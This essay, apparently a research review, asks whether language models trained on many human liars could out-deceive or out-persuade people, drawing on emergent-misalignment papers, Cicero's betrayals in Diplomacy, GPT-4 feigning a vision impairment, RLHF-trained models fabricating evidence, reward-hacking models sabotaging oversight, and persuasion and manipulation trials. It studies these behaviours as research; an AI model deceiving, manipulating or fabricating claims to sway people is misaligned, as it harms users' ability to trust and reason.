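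The model can behave like this only if its prompt reveals that the car has a defect. Adverts rarely show what the seller left out, so an advert for a sound car and one for a car with a hidden defect may be identical. A model trained only on adverts can learn how often sellers mention defects, but not when they are hiding one.

The calculation also assumes just two options, but a seller can mention a defect in many ways and can leave it out only by saying nothing. If 40% of adverts end without mentioning the defect, and the other 60% go on to mention it in sentences that start with one of six equally common words, each of those words has a probability of 10%. Ending the advert is then the most likely next step, so greedy decoding ends the advert there and omits the defect, even though most sellers disclosed it.

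Invented stories can wash out because they differ from one another. Suppose 60% of sellers explain away a strange noise with twelve different stories, each told by 5% of all sellers, while the other 40% all name the worn bearing. Greedy decoding then names the bearing. Honest people who describe the same fact tend to agree, which gives the truth an advantage over elaborate lies, but not over silence or a stock phrase such as "runs perfectly".

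### When the text points to a liar

A language model always continues a particular text, and that text may contain evidence about its author. Suppose 10% of writers are liars, and the text so far is 20 times as likely to come from a liar as from an honest writer. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the writer is a liar is

(0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) = 2/2.9, or about 69%.

Suppose nine writers in ten are honest but would each continue a text differently, while the liars would all tell the same lie. The lie is then the most likely continuation, and greedy decoding produces it every time.

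Even practised liars tell the truth much of the time, which weakens the effect. In this example, liars must tell the lie at this point more than 72.5% of the time for it to be more likely than not. But evidence accumulates over a long text. If a liar is twice as likely as an honest writer to produce each sentence, four sentences raise the chance that the writer is a liar from 10% to 64%. The model's own lies also count as evidence, so one lie can lead to another. Skill selection further strengthens deception where swindlers write most of a certain kind of text, such as emails announcing a lottery win.

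At temperature 1, a faithful copy still lies no more often overall than the writers it imitates, provided its prompts resemble the training text. It lies more in suspicious contexts and less in others, so a user who supplies only suspicious contexts will get far more lies than the average writer tells.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, looked for this kind of inference in Alpaca, a language model tuned to follow instructions. They proposed that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style, that let a model form a truthful "persona", and that untruthful sources share features that let it form an untruthful one. They gave Alpaca the TruthfulQA questions about popular misconceptions and recorded its internal activity as it processed each question. A simple classifier used this activity to predict, before Alpaca answered,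 whether the answer would be true. The classifier scored about 65% on F1, a common measure of accuracy, which was better than guessing.

The researchers then trained Alpaca on 80% of the questions, paired with either true or false answers, and tested it on the remaining 20% and on 83 misconceptions from a different collection.

| Further training | True answers on TruthfulQA, automatic judge | True answers on TruthfulQA, human judges | True answers on other misconceptions, human judges |
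|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| On true answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| On false answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |

The test questions shared no facts with the training questions, so Alpaca must have picked up something more general than individual answers. The harm carried over to the second collection more clearly than the benefit did, since a rise from 54.2% to 59.4% is well within the margin of error. Part of the gain on TruthfulQA may also come from simply answering "no", which is often correct there.

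In a more controlled experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic problems attributed to invented authors. Each symbol had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. In one version, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. The network then extended a new author's habit to a symbol it had never seen that author use. In the other version, each author was truthful about different symbols. With no consistently truthful or untruthful group to learn from, the network predicted false answers for the most truthful of the new authors. Further tests of the first kind of network found traces of both the true and the false answer in its internal activity, whichever kind of author it was imitating. Later training may therefore only have to change which answer the model picks.

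These experiments test the effect of context, not pooling. Joshi and colleagues did not measure whether a model made false statements more often than its least truthful source, and most of the falsehoods in TruthfulQA are honest mistakes. But the results make the 69% calculation more realistic, because they suggest that models track what kind of author they are imitating.

### Bad advice that spreads

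In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model started giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and correct answers caused none.

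Wang and colleagues traced much of the effect to a pattern of internal activity they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. This resembles the Bayesian example. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious character than from a helpful one, so training on a lot of it may make the model behave like that character on other subjects.

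The share of bad data matters, but even a small share can affect the model, whereas a small minority wouldn't change the result of a vote. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) tested mixtures of correct and incorrect examples on GPT-4o and found a marked loss of accuracy and safety when only 10% of the examples were wrong. Both could deteriorate by a factor of ten or more once the share of wrong examples passed 10% to 25%, and the models became extremely unreliable when fewer than half the examples were correct. Diluting the bad examples with harmless material doesn't necessarily help much. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), adding unrelated chat to bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment slightly at best, and the subject of the advice made a much larger difference.

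Language models wrote nearly all the bad examples in this research, which leaves open whether human deception has the same effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They first trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models then gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of general questions, compared with at most 0.42% after training on good advice.

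The team identified internal features that could cause the misalignment and searched a million web documents for the ones that activated those features most. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful schemes. Training on these human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. Wang and colleagues had also found only weak effects from human-written data. Broad misalignment appeared only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

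One explanation is that a story about a villain gives a model no reason to treat the assistant as the villain, whereas a harmful answer to a user's question does. If so, the large amount of deception in novels, court records and news reports may do little to make a chatbot deceptive. The style of machine-written text could also explain the result, and Vetter and colleagues do not separate the two explanations.

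A model's answers can meet the usual criteria for emergent misalignment even when its training data contains no deception. In an experiment in *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, models learned harmless but odd preferences. After training on unusual aesthetic tastes, 5.9% of a model's coherent answers met the criteria, and after training on scatological tastes, 4.5% did. An earlier study had found about 4% after training on explicitly malicious code.

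Researchers also disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mainly in very large ones. Stopping the training early usually prevented it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Yet Vetter and colleagues produced it in all four of their models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Differences in measurement may explain part of the conflict. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the rates usually reported depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the cut-off scores. They tested 8 models and 13 training sets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

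Emergent misalignment is poor evidence that pooling strengthens deception. The bad answers in a training set typically come from one language model, so there are no differences between demonstrators to cancel out. The trained models also don't show more of the fault than their demonstrator did. Every answer in Vetter and colleagues' harmful training sets was meant to be harmful, and the resulting models gave misaligned answers to about a third of general questions at most. The surprising result is that the behaviour spread to other subjects.

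### Would a pooled liar have fewer tells?

Pooling text from many liars could plausibly make a model's lies more convincing, because liars give themselves away in different ways. One piles on detail, another dodges direct questions, and a third suddenly turns formal. Suppose five swindlers write equal numbers of messages, and each has a different tell that appears in 60% of their own. A model that imitates one swindler and always picks the most likely option would show that swindler's tell every time. In the pooled messages, each tell appears only 12% of the time, so a model that imitates all five in the same way would show none.

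Each swindler has only about a 1% chance of sending five messages in a row without the tell, but the greedy model would do it every time. Over a long fraud, this consistency could make the model more skilled than the swindlers.

Like all denoising, this works only if the errors are uncorrelated, as Abreu and colleagues require. If most liars dodge direct questions, a model that pools them will dodge every one. Greedy decoding also creates a new tell, because the model sends the same message to everyone in the same situation. Two victims who compared their emails would notice the repetition, and a spam filter would detect it.

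Whether a lie works also depends on the listener. A story that reassures a first-time car buyer may alarm a mechanic. A model can adapt if the conversation reveals who is listening, but the more specific the situation, the fewer comparable lies the training data contains, just as few recorded chess games share the same middlegame position. Nobody has shown that lies told to similar people are alike enough for pooling them to cancel their flaws.

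The most common lie is not necessarily the most believable. Written records seldom show whether a lie fooled the reader, so failed lies count as much as successful ones when a model learns to predict text. Liars may drop excuses that don't work, which would make the believable ones more common. But people also keep reusing excuses that nobody believes, such as "the cheque is in the post".

A long deception must also stay consistent. The model can refer back to its earlier messages, which helps it avoid plain contradictions. But a human swindler may be following a plan that never appears in the text, such as claiming next week that an invented cousin needs money. Without such a plan, the model may begin with the most common opening and later find no convincing way to continue, as in the example of the visitor sent the wrong way to the station.

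### Cicero

The board game Diplomacy provides an unusually good record of people lying to each other. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private, then all move at the same time, and no promise is binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a Meta team's attempt to build a program that could both negotiate and play. The training data contained 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games.

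They expected ordinary language-model training to produce a model that imitated these messages but could not outperform the people who wrote them. They therefore connected their dialogue model to a planner and called the whole system Cicero. The planner predicted what the other players would do and chose moves by their expected value, which it had learned to estimate by playing against itself. It was penalized for straying too far from human play.

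The connection between the planner and the dialogue model was also the main honesty measure:

1. The team trained a model to work out which moves a conversation implied. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain how they removed suspected lies from its training data. They estimated how likely the next turn was to bring a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores.
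2. This model labelled every message in the dialogue data with the moves that the message implied. If a player promised support and then attacked, the label would ideally record support.
3. The dialogue model learned to write messages that matched their labels.
4. During a game, the planner supplied the moves that Cicero really intended to make that turn, and the dialogue model wrote a message to match.

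A lie in the data could thus teach Cicero how to make a promise without teaching it to break one. The dialogue model learned from messages that were lies when people sent them, because suspicious turns were removed only from the labelling model's training data. Filters then discarded many of the generated messages that contradicted the plan.

Cicero averaged a score of 25.8% over 40 anonymous games against 82 people, who averaged 12.4%. Bakhtin and colleagues described it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, said they had designed it "to never intentionally backstab", but that it sometimes changed its mind, according to *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* (Rock Paper Shotgun).

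Park and colleagues examined the game records and disagreed. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain this, because the plan with Germany came before the promise to England. In another case, Cicero was down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

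The dispute is partly about definitions. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a post on LessWrong, calls Cicero honest in the sense that its messages are meant to convey its current plan, but notes that it can leave things out or change its plan mid-conversation. Park and colleagues instead define deception by the pattern of behaviour, so they count a program that regularly makes promises and abandons them as deceptive.

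The design also left gaps in Cicero's honesty. The planner chose moves only for the current turn, while a model that imitated people supplied the moves for later turns. A promise about a later turn could therefore come from imitation rather than a plan, which may explain some of the betrayals. Another filter encouraged silence by removing messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects, such as ones that revealed an attack. The girlfriend reply probably came straight from imitation. The people who wrote such messages may well have been on the phone, but Cicero was not.

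Cicero is not a clean test of pooling. It used a planner and filters, and the team set its dialogue model to imitate roughly the top 20% of players. The model also drew each token at random from the most likely ones, which together made up 90% of the probability, rather than using greedy decoding.

Copying strong players may have made Cicero more honest. In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked on the project, said that Cicero performed better when it did not lie. He said the model had to overcome the "density of human lying" in its data, and that the best human players also learn that lying is a poor strategy. If he is right, a model that gets better at Diplomacy by copying good players should lie less.

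In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) independently measured Cicero's deception. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, knowing that some opponents were programs. Cicero won 20 of the games. The players recorded their planned moves before each negotiation and marked each message they sent or received as true or a lie. A program compared the promises in the messages with the moves that followed.

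| | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with a broken promise | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages that the recipient took for a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% |

Cicero broke promises about half as often as people did, yet people suspected it twice as often. The broken-promise figures are rough, because only about half of the cases the program flagged were genuine. Still, these results do not suggest that Cicero deceived people more often or more skilfully than a typical player did. Jonathan May, a co-author, went further in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), arguing that Cicero's messages are things Diplomacy players have said before and do not reflect what it is doing. But in the makers' own evaluation, experts judged 93% of its unfiltered messages consistent with its plan.

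In the same games, people sent 45 deliberate lies to other people, and the recipients caught only five. They marked 162 of the 2,276 messages as lies, and marking that many at random would have caught about three. Human lies in fast games of Diplomacy apparently contain few tells that other players can use, so removing tells would help a liar very little there. It might help more against a friend who knows the liar well or a program trained to detect lies, since either might notice many more tells.

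### Deception learned from winning

A program can also learn deception without imitating anyone. Bakhtin and colleagues note that a program can become superhuman at multiplayer poker purely by playing against itself. Park and colleagues give the example of Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University that bluffed people into folding. A program that learns by self-play discovers bluffing because it wins money, so it would learn to bluff even if there were no liars in the data.

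To see why, suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100. The opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200. If a third of such bets are bluffs, calling wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 the rest of the time, for an average of zero, the same as folding. Careful opponents can be expected to fold against a player who bluffs less often than this and to call against one who bluffs more often.

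Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most common action, can spoil this balance and make a program worse at deceiving than the people it copied. If good players bluff with a certain weak hand 30% of the time, a greedy copy never bluffs with it. Its opponents can then learn to fold whenever it bets. The copy could avoid this by always bluffing with some weak hands and never with others. Training for winnings rewards the right overall proportion of bluffs, but imitation doesn't ensure it.

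The causes can be difficult to separate in Park and colleagues' other examples. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, learned to send troops to one place as a distraction while it planned to attack elsewhere. But according to Brown and colleagues, AlphaStar used policies learned by imitation as well as reinforcement learning, so it may have picked up the idea from people. GPT-4 pretended to have a vision impairment to persuade a person to solve a test designed to keep out bots. People have surely used similar excuses, but GPT-4 had also been through post-training and was pursuing a task its testers had set.

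Language models can also become more deceptive when a reward encourages cheating. Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. These models did not become malicious in general, but they became more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more often. The cause here is the reward, which would remain even if the training text contained no human liars.

### A test with bluffers

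None of these studies trained a model on many deceivers and compared it with the best of them. The chess experiment by Zhang and colleagues, with its rating cutoffs, is a good template for such a study.

Suppose thousands of people play a bluffing game online. In each round, a writer sees a picture and describes it in a few sentences to a reader who can't see it. A coin that only the writer sees decides whether the description must be true or false. The reader then decides whether to believe it. Because the coin makes half of all descriptions false, nobody can gain an advantage by lying more or less often, so the game measures only skill.

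Each false description counts as a game of chess, which the writer wins if the reader believes it and the reader wins otherwise. The usual rating formula then gives every writer a rating for lying. As in the chess study, the researchers would set three rating cutoffs and train a separate model on text from the writers below each one. The training text would include the picture, the coin and the description, but it would leave out the reader's decision because that would teach the model which lies had worked.

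A small network trained from scratch might write too poorly for this game. A language model pretrained on internet text would write better, but it would also have learned from many other people's lies. To control for this, the researchers could train a second copy only on true descriptions and then ask it to lie. They should use a language model without post-training, since reinforcement learning could teach a model to persuade.

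New readers would then judge descriptions from the models at several temperatures, alongside new ones from the best writers below each cutoff. Those writers need to play again because the highest of many ratings is partly luck. Distinguishing a writer whom readers believe 60% of the time from a model they believe 65% of the time would take roughly 1,500 false descriptions from each. Writers should also have plenty of time, so that the model doesn't win just because they were rushed.

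If the argument about tells is right, readers should believe the pooled model more as its temperature falls, until they believe it more than the best writer it learned from. A model trained on the same amount of text by a single writer should gain less, because it would keep that writer's habitual tells. If liars share their tells, lowering the temperature should make the pooled model easier to catch.

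The researchers would also have to vary how many of the model's descriptions each reader sees. Someone who reads only one can't notice that the model always lies in the same way, but someone who reads fifty might. In a longer version, readers could question the writer for ten turns before deciding, which would test whether a model trained on many people's lies can stay consistent.

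## Persuasion compared with human writers, 2023 to 2026

Nobody has yet run such a test on liars, but researchers have often compared models with people at persuasion, which includes honest argument as well as deceit. In 2023 Cunningham looked for evidence that language models could write superhumanly persuasive prose. The models did fairly well in all of the several recent papers that compared their texts with people's, but none clearly showed that they were better, so Cunningham rated the models as comparable to the average person.

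By 2026, models were changing more minds in text conversations than champion debaters did. This may not be transcendence, because those models had gone through extensive post-training and nobody compared them with the people whose writing they had learned to predict.

### Measuring persuasion

The usual method is a randomised trial. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as a policy proposal, from 0 to 100. Some then read a persuasive message or chat with a persuader, while a control group does neither or chats about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again. If average agreement ends at 58 in the first group and 50 in the control group, the effect is 8 percentage points.

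Other studies measure what people do. Researchers can count how often quiz takers choose the answer a persuader recommended, with money at stake for both, or they can count petition signatures or money given to charity. Asking readers how persuasive a text seems is easiest, but Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) warn in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* that such ratings may overstate real influence.

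Even a real change of opinion may not predict action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 people. Chatbots raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that the chatbots' effects on attitudes correlated with their effects on behaviour.

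Most studies compare the model with the average human persuader rather than the best one, because the average is easier to measure. Some listeners are much easier to persuade than others, so one conversation reveals little about a persuader's skill, and the top scorer in a small sample may just have been lucky.

### Level with ordinary writers

*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found that AI agents were as persuasive as people overall. These agents included virtual assistants and robot journalists, so the result is not specific to language models.

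*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* comes closest to testing pure imitation, because it used the original GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text. Among people who had read no article on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the propagandists' claim about it. Agreement was 47.4% among people who read real propaganda and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's version, so GPT-3 was almost as persuasive as the propagandists.

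In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 political messages, then tested the messages on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. Larger models generally predict text better, so this suggests that once a model can write a competent message, better imitation makes a single message little more persuasive.

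Hölbling and colleagues then pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that directly compared language models with people. The average difference in persuasiveness was practically zero (0.02 standard deviations), but results varied widely between studies. The type of model, the topic and the format together seemed to explain most of this variation, though an analysis of only 12 estimates can easily fit chance patterns. Their search ended in May 2025, and seven of the 12 estimates came from single messages rather than conversations.

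### Paid persuaders and wrong answers

In the main experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, some chatted with a human persuader and some chatted with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. The 354 human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

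| Persuader's task | Correct answers, working alone | With a paid person | With Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Argue for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was more persuasive than human persuaders when arguing for either right or wrong answers, and its lead was larger for wrong ones. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude recommended it and 35.4% of the time when a human did.

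Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point per quiz question, mostly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed confident of a right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. A deceptive model may therefore lose influence over people who deal with it repeatedly and can detect the deception.

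A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first experiment. It beat them only when it argued for wrong answers, by 34.7% to 28.2%. So not all leading models were more persuasive than humans yet, and the comparison was only with the average of people recruited online.

### Debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models against much stronger human persuaders. In three experiments, people in Britain chatted about one of ten policy proposals with a person or with one of several leading models, without being told which. Some of the human persuaders were ordinary online workers. Others were "selected" workers, roughly the top tenth of 1,154 who entered a four-round persuasion tournament. The rest were debaters who had all reached at least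 the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | The models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 selected online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
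| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The real models beat every human group, while a model with an effect of 6 points would have beaten the ordinary workers and lost to all the others. The coached debaters practised against the model that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

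Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately. None of the 318 estimates, which count the coached debaters twice, exceeded the models' average. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, about 4 points below it. The method pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the models' average, but about 16 would be expected by chance. So the models met something close to the strong standard among the people tested.

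In a fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers were probably more used to talking than typing.

Most of the influence did not last. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither the models' nor the humans' effect on donations was detectable about four and a half months later.

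### Speed, length and facts

The debaters averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and their lead over the coached debaters dropped from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

The advantage over experts thus depended on writing more, faster, or both. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot separate their effects. The chat program also prevented people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, so a campaign worker who could paste from a file of good arguments might do better.

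Longer replies contain more checkable claims. An unrestricted model made about 37 per conversation and a restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But the number of claims probably doesn't explain everything. Coaching raised the debaters' output by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies that they made only four or five per conversation afterwards. The restricted models made more than twice as many but were only as persuasive as the coached debaters.

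The restricted models' conversations lasted as many turns as the unrestricted models' did, so patience does not explain why the restricted models lost influence. The human persuaders also showed no sign of tiring over repeated conversations.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude succeeded partly because it used more confident words, such as "completely" and "totally". In the debater experiments, however, the models used fewer such words than people did.

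Models can also tailor an argument to the listener, but this has made little difference so far. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Giving a model information about its listener, such as their initial opinion or demographic details, added only 0.43 points to its persuasive effect on average. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), readers rated models' donation appeals slightly more persuasive than people's, but rated personalised appeals no higher than generic ones.

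The format matters far more. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5. Cunningham's comparisons used written texts, so part of the apparent progress since 2023 may come from the switch to conversation.

### Copying persuaders and training for persuasion

The 2025 experiments also tested imitation directly. Hackenburg and colleagues trained two open models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. This added 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A different method added 2.32 points. The team trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, had the chatbot write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and used the one with the highest predicted effect.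 This raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The second method draws on people's unspoken sense of what persuades them, a form of what Cunningham calls tacit knowledge. Like training on human ratings, this method goes beyond imitation.

The persuaders in those 9,000 conversations were language models, so the failure of copying is weaker evidence against pooled human technique than it seems. Selecting conversations by their outcome may also have favoured listeners who were easy to persuade over especially good replies.

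*Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) is more favourable to imitation, describing a model trained on persuasive human content that did better on a few tasks than the more persuasive samples in the human data. Doing better than those samples is harder than doing better than the average writer, though not necessarily as hard as doing better than the best one. Choosing training examples for their persuasiveness also supplies a signal that plain imitation lacks.

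Developers' post-training can also have a large effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025, apparently differed only in their post-training, yet the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. The team estimated that using ten times as much computing power for the original training would add only about 1.6 points.

Comparisons with models without post-training are rare, partly because such models often don't do what the prompt asks. In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions* (2024), models had to choose the better of two arguments and justify the choice. Two Llama 2 models without instruction training failed to give valid justifications. They may still have learned something about persuasion, since a text predictor can continue a prompt without following its instructions.

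Post-training can even make a model better at defending wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared a model's arguments before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both versions made up evidence. Before the training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and the model could switch answers partway through an argument. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its mistakes harder to spot. This improvement came from learning what human judges accept, rather than from combining what many liars had written.

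### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

In the 2025 experiments, the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Telling models to rely on facts and evidence was the most effective of eight prompts, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. With this prompt, though, only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. Training for persuasion lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points. The later version of GPT-4o was also about 13 points less accurate than the earlier one.

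In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, a conversation contained about 22 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average conversation contained fewer than six claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations therefore produced six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one.

The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the team told a model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it became no more persuasive. Imitating successful conversations made the open models about 5 points more accurate but no more persuasive. The errors may just be a by-product of making so many claims.

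In the 2026 debater experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

### Reasons and manipulation

Most of these measurements count any change of mind as success, whether the person was given good evidence or was misled. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines rational persuasion as offering relevant facts and sound reasons that the listener can examine. It defines manipulation as bypassing or weakening the listener's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, and treats deception as a special case of manipulation.

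Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal and, in one condition, told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of its replies in that condition contained such a tactic, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their views. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, perhaps because the model used them more on people who were already resisting. In finance and health, the version with manipulative instructions was more persuasive on some measures of belief.

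In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. The main comparison was between these two conditions. Nearly all the theories were false. The table shows the three experiments with GPT-4o.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
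|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Told to use only true claims | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

With permission to lie, the model was about equally good at misleading people and correcting them. Instructing it to be truthful made it much less effective at misleading them, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard version's effect, largely because it selected true facts and left out their context. Checking claims one by one would miss some of this manipulation.

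Neither of these two studies compared the models with human persuaders. Among the studies that did, the one by Liu and colleagues separated honest from deceptive goals most clearly, by assigning persuaders right or wrong answers to defend, but a persuader could still defend a right answer with a bad argument. The debater experiments measured changes of opinion, however the persuader produced them. The models had instructions to provide information but gave a mixture of true and false claims, so their lead does not measure skill at manipulation.

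### How much imitation explains

These results are weak evidence about the mechanism behind the chess models, because the persuasive chatbots of 2025 and 2026 had gone through post-training, none of the comparisons isolated the effect of lowering the temperature, and the human persuaders were not the people the models had learned to imitate. The later advantage came most clearly from the volume of claims, the conversational format and training beyond imitation. The original GPT-3, which was trained only to imitate, was slightly less persuasive than the propagandists.

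Imitation may still have supplied much of the material. Unlike a debater, who has to research a policy, a model has already learned from the specialists who wrote about it, as in skill selection. It probably also learned from human writing how to build a decent argument. At human length and speed, the model was about as good as a coached debater, which is impressive but not better than the best debaters.

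The debater experiments produced about 6,200 conversations with human persuaders, nearly all with a measured outcome, which would allow a proper test. Researchers could take a model that has had no post-training, train it only on these conversations, keep its replies to human length, and see whether it becomes more persuasive than the best of those people as they lower the temperature. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the experiments, does not allow the team to share most of the transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with their outcomes could help someone train a more persuasive model.
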